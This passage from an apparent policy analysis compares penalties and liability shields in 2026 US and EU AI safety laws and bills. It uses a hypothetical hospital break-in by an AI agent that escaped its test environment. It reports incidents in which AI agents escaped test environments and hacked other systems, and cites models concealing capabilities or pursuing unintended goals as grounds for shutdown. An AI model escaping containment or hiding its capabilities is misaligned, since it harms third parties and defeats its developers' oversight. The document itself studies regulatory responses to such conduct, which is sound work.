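Much of the accord resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress in June to require, but nobody enforces it. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

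Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had warned Senate leaders against relying on such promises. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government rather than the companies should set them.

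Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee the day after the signing that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could help hold AI companies to account. A company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one would be an obvious candidate for such a case. But the Federal Trade Commission would have to choose to bring it, under a president who had just praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

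*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The accord itself sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a $1 million penalty for large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state Attorney General can seek the penalty. It applies when a developer fails to publish or file a required document, makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework.

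SB 53 does not make each day a separate violation. If the developer in the hospital case reported the break-in a month late, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the late report, and could seek more only for other violations, such as breaking a promise in its framework.

Coverage of New York's RAISE Act from the summer of 2025 gives outdated maximum penalties. The bill the legislature passed that June set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, and her office announced in December 2025 that the maximums would be $1 million and $3 million.

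The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state Attorney General sues for penalties when a developer fails to file a required report or makes false statements. Injured people cannot sue under the act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

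Illinois's SB 315, now also law, complements the other two by requiring independent verification of key disclosures, as OpenAI's Lehane wrote in July. He describes the three laws' duties but not their penalties, so his account supports the claim that Illinois is stricter about auditing, but not that it punishes breaches more heavily. A reader would need the act's enforcement section to establish that.

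### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these duties. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches them up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

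The fixed amount exceeds 3 percent only for companies with turnover below €500 million, so the percentage determines the maximum fine for the largest developers. The 7 percent maximum quoted in some summaries of the Act comes from a different article and applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, rather than to breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to use its enforcement powers over these models. It can request documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act does not give injured people a claim for damages.

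### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to. They must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
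- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge continuously whether their safety measures are adequate.

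The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), fines a large developer $10,000 for each day it operates without registering. Breaching the reporting, framework or audit duties costs up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The same maximum applies to a very large developer that obstructs its assessor or misleads the government about an assessment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the maximum for defying an emergency order to suspend a model at $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation is also a crime.

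If the hospital's developer were a month late with its report under this bill, it would face a penalty of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The break-in would clearly qualify as an incident, because the definition includes loss of control of a model and the bill covers internal use.

Under the bill, the US Attorney General can sue for penalties and an injunction, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports. This would give the states some protection if the federal government did not want to act, but the protection is limited because a federal case over the same violations puts the state's case on hold.

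After each assessment, a very large developer must describe in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the assessor's recommendations. It must then send the government the assessor's opinion on whether that is enough. The bill punishes a missing or misleading response, but its assessment section contains no separate penalty for a developer that honestly says it will not make the recommended changes. If the danger is imminent, the assessor must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can consider an emergency order. In less urgent cases, the government might have to show that the developer had broken its own framework, which the bill does punish.

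Neither the transparency section nor the assessment section gives injured people a right to sue the developer. The assessment section creates one private claim, against the assessor, for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

### The other federal proposals

By December 4, Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill's penalties may differ from those in the July text and would need to be checked separately.

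The AI Kill Switch Act has higher daily fines. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and, generally, models developed with at least $100 million of computing power, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

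These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so. They could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking that ability and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. Possible grounds for an order include at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, a model that conceals its capabilities, and a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

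The hospital break-in falls well short of the thresholds for deaths and damage, but the Secretary could rely on the unintended goal. The developer would probably cite the bill's exemption for adversarial tests in controlled conditions. That argument looks weak because the test stopped being controlled once the agent reached the internet.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would carry out the evaluations, as in the FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act's main sanction is a ban on selling a model without approval, rather than a fine. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim and colleagues report that none of these bills would preempt stronger state laws.

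Senate negotiators have discussed what they call a "duty of care" for AI developers, which sounds more like tort law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In a negligence case, an injured person has to prove the breach after the harm is done. Under the Senate idea, the company would have to produce the evidence, and an official could request it before anyone was hurt.

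The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text when Stan described the draft that month. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Without a text, nobody can tell what a company would owe for failing to supply the proof, or whether an injured person could rely on the duty. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in October that the bill appeared to be a long way from a deal.

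None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The maximums against Meta's revenue

Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, its latest full year, or roughly $550 million a day. California's maximum penalty of $1 million therefore equals about two and a half minutes of Meta's revenue. The table applies each maximum to a single 90-day violation, both for Meta and for an imaginary developer with revenue of $10 billion. It assumes each law or bill covers both companies. This may be wrong for Meta under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the bill counts revenue from AI and Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

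| Measure and breach | Enforcer | Maximum after 90 days | Share of Meta's revenue | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, any breach | Nobody | None | 0% | 0% |
| SB 53, any covered breach | California Attorney General | $1 million | 0.0005% | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | New York Attorney General | $3 million | 0.0015% | 0.03% |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), missing report | US and opted-in state attorneys general | $90 million | 0.04% | 0.9% |
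| AI Kill Switch Act, no switch | Federal government | $180 million | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), defying an order | Federal government | $900 million | 0.45% | 9% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | Federal government | $1.8 billion | 0.9% | 18% |
| EU AI Act, breach of a model duty | European Commission | 3% of turnover: about $6 billion for Meta, $300 million for the smaller company | 3% | 3% |

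These are ceilings, and actual penalties could be far lower. California's statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. Committing several violations at once would raise a company's total under any of the American measures.

The ranking of the penalties in the table depends on the size of the company. For Meta, the European fine is the largest by a wide margin. For the smaller developer, defying an order under either House bill for 90 days would cost several times the European maximum.

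Which fine is larger also depends on how long the breach lasts. A daily fine overtakes the turnover-based maximum after a number of days equal to that maximum divided by the daily amount. At $20 million a day, that takes 15 days for the smaller developer and about 300 days for Meta. At $1 million a day, it takes 300 days for the smaller developer and more than 16 years for Meta. A daily fine is therefore good at making a company end a breach it could end quickly, such as an overdue report, but it does much less to penalize a breach that is soon over. If a developer publishes a false statement and corrects it the next day, the daily fines add up to very little, whereas the government could still fine it a percentage of turnover.

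Anthropic's proposal for penalties that rise with global revenue would put American law closer to the European model.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to use these laws. New York's has not yet taken effect, and California is still working out how to implement SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere.

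The European Commission seems likely to provide the first major test of enforcement. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). A formal investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law, and the Commission might end it without a fine.

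The companies may also have a good defense. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the law therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The developer in the hospital case could make the same argument, since its agent was months from release. The Commission might reply that a failed test is evidence of how well a company manages the risks of models it already sells in Europe. If the defense succeeds, the 3 percent maximum won't apply to the kind of accident that prompted the investigations.

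The most forceful US action against a frontier developer so far has used export controls rather than these frontier-safety laws. In June 2026, after researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This effectively took both models off the market, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The withdrawal lasted from June 12 to July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

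### Why blocking a release can cost more than a fine

If two blocked models had been bringing in $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, a 19-day withdrawal, the length of Anthropic's, would cost their developer roughly $520 million in sales. That is 520 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The loss could be smaller if customers moved to the company's older models, or larger if they switched to a competitor and stayed.

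Frontier models lose their lead quickly, so a company that has to delay a release by three months may find that rivals have already matched its model. By contrast, a company that is fined can keep selling while its lawyers contest the amount.

The effect of a block also depends on how much a company relies on selling access to its models, which can't be seen from total revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell such access, so a block would hit their core business. Meta could lose a model and continue to sell advertising, so a large turnover-based fine might well be the greater threat to it.

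A power to block still needs a penalty behind it, because a company could ignore the order. The daily fines can be smaller than the sales a company would keep by doing so. A developer that defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would pay at most $20 million a day for a single violation, while the two models in the example would bring in $27 million a day. The maximum fine exceeds sales only if the models earn less than $7.3 billion a year. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its maximum of $10 million a day, that threshold is $3.65 billion. Running a model is expensive, so the profit from defiance would be smaller than these figures suggest, and few companies would want to defy the government openly. Even so, the FRONTIER Act's criminal offense for willful violations is important to enforcing its order, because a company cannot simply pay it out of sales.

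Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can issue an order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hospital break-in killed one patient and injured four, so the Secretary would have to find that further testing might lead to something far worse. An order could cover development and internal use, and could therefore stop the tests.

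The bill also limits how long officials can keep a model off the market. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. These orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export controls for that purpose in June, which the bill would appear to rule out.

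Such limits have a practical justification. The Next Web notes that the administration that would control the kill switch had blacklisted Anthropic from federal use after the company refused to let its models power autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It adds that critics fear officials could use a shutdown power as a political weapon. An official who can stop a company's main product can also extract concessions by threatening to do so, without issuing an order that a court could review.

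## Checking whether a proposal shields developers from existing law

A bill can add new duties and penalties, and be accurately described as AI regulation, yet leave a developer owing less than before. Suppose the hospital break-in had seriously injured 100 patients, and courts would have awarded them an average of $2 million each. The developer would owe $200 million for negligence. Now suppose a legislature passes a bill that sets a $1 million penalty for failing to publish a safety framework and ends negligence claims against any developer that has published one. A developer that published a framework would then owe nothing.

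A bill can reduce developers' liability under existing law through a safe harbor, preemption of state claims, or a rule that complying with the statute is a defense. Such a clause is often only a sentence or two long, and its heading may not mention liability.

### The wording to look for

The table shows what different phrases would do to the patients' negligence claim if the developer had complied with the statute.

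| Wording about a developer that complied | Effect on the patients' claim |
|---|---|
| It "shall not be held liable" | The claim fails however careless the developer was, unless an exception applies |
| It has "an affirmative defense" | The claim fails if the developer proves that it complied |
| Compliance creates "a rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care | The claim survives, but the patients need evidence to overcome the presumption |
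| Compliance "is evidence of" reasonable care | The jury weighs it with everything else |
| Compliance "does not exempt" the developer from liability | The claim survives, although a court could still find conflict preemption |

The last phrase is a savings clause, and it comes from the federal car-safety statute at issue in *Geier*. Under that statute, a person injured in a car that met every federal standard can generally still argue that a careful manufacturer would have done more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* would strike "does not exempt" and make compliance an exemption, which shows that changing a few words can turn a savings clause into a shield. One of the amendment's stated purposes is to stop common-law suits from supplanting federal standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026),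 a bill introduced in August, has the same aim. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the House AI drafts. His June AI draft preserves common-law claims, so his position on cars is not a reliable guide to his position on AI.

### Illinois SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in the Illinois Senate on February 4, 2026. The bill's liability shield is in a section headed "Frontier model transparency", which says that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions.

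A critical harm has to be large enough and has to come about in a particular way. It must involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled it by one of two routes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a human did it

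Under the bill's text, such a weapon counts as a critical harm only if the casualties or damage reach the threshold. News accounts could mislead readers on this point. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), for example, lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself.

To qualify for protection, a developer must satisfy three conditions:

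1. It did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harm.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and adhered to it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

The protocol need only give a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing procedures, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, and the developer can redact trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum level of safety.

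A developer could also avoid the publishing conditions. They would not apply to a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially, in capabilities or risk, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would be "deemed to have complied" once it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements, or signed an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework would also count.

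Most of the leading companies would therefore have had little left to do, since they had already signed the EU code or its safety chapter and had to publish frameworks under California's SB 53. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. If Illinois had accepted California's law as substantially similar, that framework could have helped protect xAI from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

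The bill has no fine for a developer that publishes nothing. Publication is only a condition of protection, so a developer that didn't publish would lose the shield and otherwise be in the same position as before. The bill also has no savings clause; one that preserved all common-law claims would have contradicted the shield and left the bill with hardly any effect. In the bill's favor, it would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, so the shield might not have lasted long.

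### The hospital case with 100 serious injuries

Suppose the hospital is in Chicago and Illinois law governs the patients' claims. In the original case, with one death and four injuries, SB 3444 would not affect the patients' ability to sue for negligence because the harm is far below the bill's threshold.

A hundred serious injuries meet the threshold. The harm also came about by one of the two routes, because nobody told the agent to enter the hospital's system and a human who did the same would probably have committed a crime. The bill protects developers only above the threshold, so a developer could be better off after a larger accident. At $2 million each, 99 serious injuries could cost it $198 million, and the hundredth could reduce that to zero. The bill doesn't define "serious injury", so the patients' lawyers might argue that some of their clients' injuries were not serious, and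 the developer's lawyers might argue that they were.

The developer's team skipped a week of checks that would have found the flaw in the barrier, and nobody at the company knew about the flaw. The company's published protocol described its testing in general terms and didn't promise those checks. The company had published no transparency report because the agent was still months from release. The patients might object to that, but if the company had agreed to be bound by the EU requirements, it could answer that it was deemed to have complied. It was careless rather than reckless, so the patients would probably lose even if they could prove every element of negligence. They could still sue the hospital if it had failed to keep proper backups, because the bill protects only the developer.

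The result might change if the protocol had specifically promised the checks, because the company would then have failed to adhere to its own protocol. The company could argue that its EU commitment made up for this too, but a vague protocol would still be safer for it in court than a precise one.

**The reckless developer.** An engineer warns in an email that the agent could get through the barrier and reach the internet. Her managers read it and run the test that afternoon to keep to the schedule. The email is strong evidence of recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The company would reply that its managers foresaw an escape at most, and that the question under the bill is whether they recklessly caused the "critical harms", which means harm to 100 people. If the court sided with the patients, the company would lose the shield. The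 patients would still have to prove negligence under ordinary law, but they would have a good case for punitive damages.

The developer might even argue that deemed compliance covers the ban on recklessness, because the clause refers to the whole subsection. Better drafting would have ruled this argument out, though a court would probably reject it anyway because signing a code doesn't show what a manager knew at a particular time.

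Both developers ran the same test behind the same faulty barrier, and only the email distinguishes them. Requiring proof that a developer consciously ignored a risk gives companies some reason not to look for flaws, or at least not to write them down, because it is hard to prove without a record of the risk. In a negligence case, a court instead asks what a reasonable developer would have done, so ignorance of an obvious flaw is no defense.

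### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

Tolomia reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill, arguing for a federal framework over a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements." A company spokesperson, Jamie Radice, told Wired that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Neither reason explains why a careless developer should be immune.

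Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, as saying that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The phrase "all liability" slightly overstates the bill's effect, because the bill left claims for smaller harms and for reckless conduct in place. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

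Two law professors criticized SB 3444's test in the same article. Gabriel Weil thought developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, so Lior's point about proof applies less to it, but an injured person would still need evidence from inside the company.

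OpenAI later disavowed the shield. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May, Niedermeyer said "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that obtained the testimony and first reported it. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards, and that OpenAI had been "silent" on the safe harbor. OpenAI's June blueprint takes a consistent but milder position, opposing "blanket safe harbors".

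Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. The bill's protocols, reports and recognition of federal and European rules are all ways of qualifying for the safe harbor, so without it there would be almost nothing left to support. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The disavowal is still useful evidence, because legislators can quote it if OpenAI supports a similar clause again.

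The bill never reached a vote. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Senate could in principle revive the bill before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

Meanwhile, both companies had endorsed SB 315, which Transformer describes as a successor to SB 3261 with third-party audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Within about a month, OpenAI went from supporting a shield that imposed almost no duties to supporting binding duties in the same state.

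### OpenAI's March 2025 request

SB 3444 resembled an exchange that OpenAI had proposed to the federal government a year earlier. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the Commerce Department on national security and on evaluating their models, and would receive liability protections in return. OpenAI named preemption of state rules on frontier-model security as one of these protections, which implied there might be others.

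OpenAI did not specify which lawsuits the protections would block. If they shielded developers only from state safety regulations, the hospital patients could still sue for negligence. If they covered civil liability more generally, the patients could lose their claims because the developer had let federal officials examine a model. The request also included no standard the model would have to meet, so the company might have kept its protection even after an unfavorable review.

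OpenAI made a narrower request that August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat participation in federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law. Such a rule need not affect lawsuits. It might only spare a company that has signed the EU code from preparing a second set of similar documents for California. SB 3444 contained almost the same rule, but under that bill compliance brought immunity. To judge a clause with the words "deemed to have complied", a reader therefore needs to know what the bill gives a company that complies.

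### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors their products make when "learned professionals", such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, use those products to serve clients. It has not become law.

In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's uses, tests and limits, and a model specification, which describes how the developer intends it to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep the documents up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

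The RISE Act wouldn't protect the developer in the hospital case, because no professional was using the agent. It would apply if a kidney specialist at the same hospital relied on an AI tool that wrongly recommended postponing a patient's dialysis. The patient could still sue the specialist for malpractice but generally could not sue the tool's developer for carelessness. The argument for this is that the specialist, unlike the developer, knows the patient and can check the recommendation. That argument is strongest when the documents disclose the weakness that caused the injury. If the developer carelessly missed the weakness, the specialist would have had no warning either, and the patient might have no successful claim against anyone.

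The RISE Act covers a narrower group of users than SB 3444 but a wider range of injuries, because it has no threshold of 100 victims. It would also require developers to publish more about how their models work.

### California's SB 813

In its original form in early 2025, California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury and property damage. These terms were stricter than SB 3444's, since an outside body would have had to judge the model before the developer got any benefit.

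The value of certification would depend heavily on the certifier. A strict certifier might have found the flaw when testing the barrier and prevented the break-in. But if a lax one had approved the barrier, the patients would have had to contend with that approval in court. An affirmative defense could have ended their case, while a rebuttable presumption would have let them respond with evidence that the certifier never examined the barrier.

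OpenAI endorsed the 2026 version in September, while the bill was waiting for the governor. Lehane described it in one line as a bill about designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. That description doesn't mention protection from lawsuits, but it is too short to settle what legal effect an assessment has. Summaries from 2025 don't help because the bill has changed. Checking for legal protection requires searching the final text for "defense", "presumption" and "reasonable care". Even if the bill has no clause protecting developers, a developer could show a jury a favorable assessment as evidence that it had been careful.

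### Preemption in the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The section containing this ban is titled "Federalization" of state laws, and Trahan's office used the same word for what would happen to the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

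The draft is much narrower than the moratorium Congress considered in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It started as a ten-year ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The June draft also has savings provisions. The section-by-section summary on Obernolte's website lists laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI as exempt from preemption. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that product liability claims would survive.

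The hospital patients could therefore still sue for negligence, but a savings clause limited to common-law remedies does not protect every right a legislature might add. Suppose California passed a law in 2027 that let patients sue a developer for inadequate containment during testing. The draft defines "development" to include evaluating a model before deployment, and defines deploying a model as making it available for use, copying or combination with other software. Because the hospital agent was still in testing, the draft would probably displace the new California claim.

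Specialists disagree about how much other state law the draft would preempt. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks courts would look at what a law does rather than how a state labels it. He relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law prohibited the state from doing. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training models by rewriting it as a rule about selling them. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly preempt Texas and Colorado laws on AI systems as well as the frontier-safety laws, and might preempt some child-safety laws for chatbots.

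*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock repeatedly leaves out the word "model". Few companies train frontier models, but a great many companies and individuals build applications on them. Most state laws regulate those applications, and a chatbot operator can usually comply by adding filters, age checks or parental controls without retraining the model.

The reply is persuasive about most existing laws. It is less convincing about future laws that companies could obey only by changing how they train or test a model, and these worry Bullock more. He expects states to pass stronger safety laws from 2027 to 2029, when the preemption would apply, because the risks will become harder to deny. He also grants that no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

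The remaining risk for the patients is conflict preemption. Under the draft, licensed private organizations would assess whether a developer's safety measures were adequate. After a favorable assessment, the developer could cite *Geier* and argue that a jury should not second-guess the system Congress had set up. The patients seem to have the better argument, because nothing in the official summary makes an assessment a defense and the savings provisions weigh against treating it as one. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding Anthropic's proposed rule that compliance creates no immunity, safe harbor or presumption.

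The draft's one outright shield is for assessors, whom the section-by-section summary describes as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". The patients could not sue an assessor that had carelessly approved the faulty barrier. The July FRONTIER Act later allowed claims for willful misconduct, but not for carelessness.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It still contained preemption, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (Americans for Responsible Innovation). Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared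 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The case for shields, and the replies

Supporters often begin by arguing for uniform rules across states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the reasons Obernolte and Trahan gave for their draft, and Niedermeyer made a similar argument in Illinois. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so fifty sets of audits and reporting deadlines would raise costs without improving safety much.

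This is a good argument for a single set of disclosure rules, but a much weaker one for ending negligence suits. The basic duty to take reasonable care is already similar across the states, and SB 3444 would have made Illinois an exception. Congress can also unify the disclosure rules without limiting lawsuits, as the June draft mostly tries to do. Some critics oppose even that approach. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state AI laws would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms.

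A stronger reason for limiting lawsuits themselves is to make companies' costs predictable. A company can budget for audits and reports, but it can't easily predict what a jury will award after a disaster, and insurers may not want to cover the risk. The company might therefore withhold a model, or delay it for years, even if the expected benefits to the public were larger than the expected harm. With a shield, it would know in advance what it had to do.

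The shield would make the cost predictable for the company by moving it to other people. In the enlarged hospital case, the $200 million in losses would fall on the patients, their families, their health insurers and public programs, none of whom had control over the barrier. A legislature could limit the uncertainty in other ways, such as compulsory insurance or a cap on damages. Federal law on nuclear accidents requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and also limits total liability.

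A safe harbor can also encourage companies to disclose what they know. Without one, a developer's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible, for fear that every risk it describes will become evidence against it. This argument was stronger in early 2025, when publishing a safety framework was mostly voluntary. Now that three states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish one, a legislature that offers immunity for the same document gets little in return.

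Where the fear of disclosure is real, a narrower protection may be enough. Two federal laws offer such protection without excusing a company for causing an accident. One keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits but lets the suits go ahead with other evidence. The other, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which the June draft would extend, lets companies share information about threats without risking an antitrust case.

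Supporters of certification argue that a legal benefit would lead more companies to accept outside examination. That could be valuable if the examiners were strict. But under the Illinois audit law, which Bullock criticizes, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient. Bullock thinks the uncertain prospect of tort liability would eventually be the only thing discouraging companies from hiring an auditor that would approve anything. If passing an audit also gave the company immunity, that discouragement would disappear, and a lenient auditor would become more valuable to its clients.

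A liability shield is easier to defend if a demanding, independent examiner decides who gets it and if injured people can get compensation from another source. The federal vaccine program meets the second condition. Since the 1980s, Congress has protected manufacturers from many lawsuits over vaccine injuries, and a tax on vaccines pays for a fund from which injured people can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. SB 3444 would have taken away the hospital patients' negligence claims without creating such a fund.

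## Checking whether injured people could recover damages

A savings clause leaves injured people with whatever claims they had before, so its value to them depends on how strong those claims are. The Trump administration is relying on them. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules. The legal experts Eastland interviewed were less sure. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

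### What counts as reasonable care

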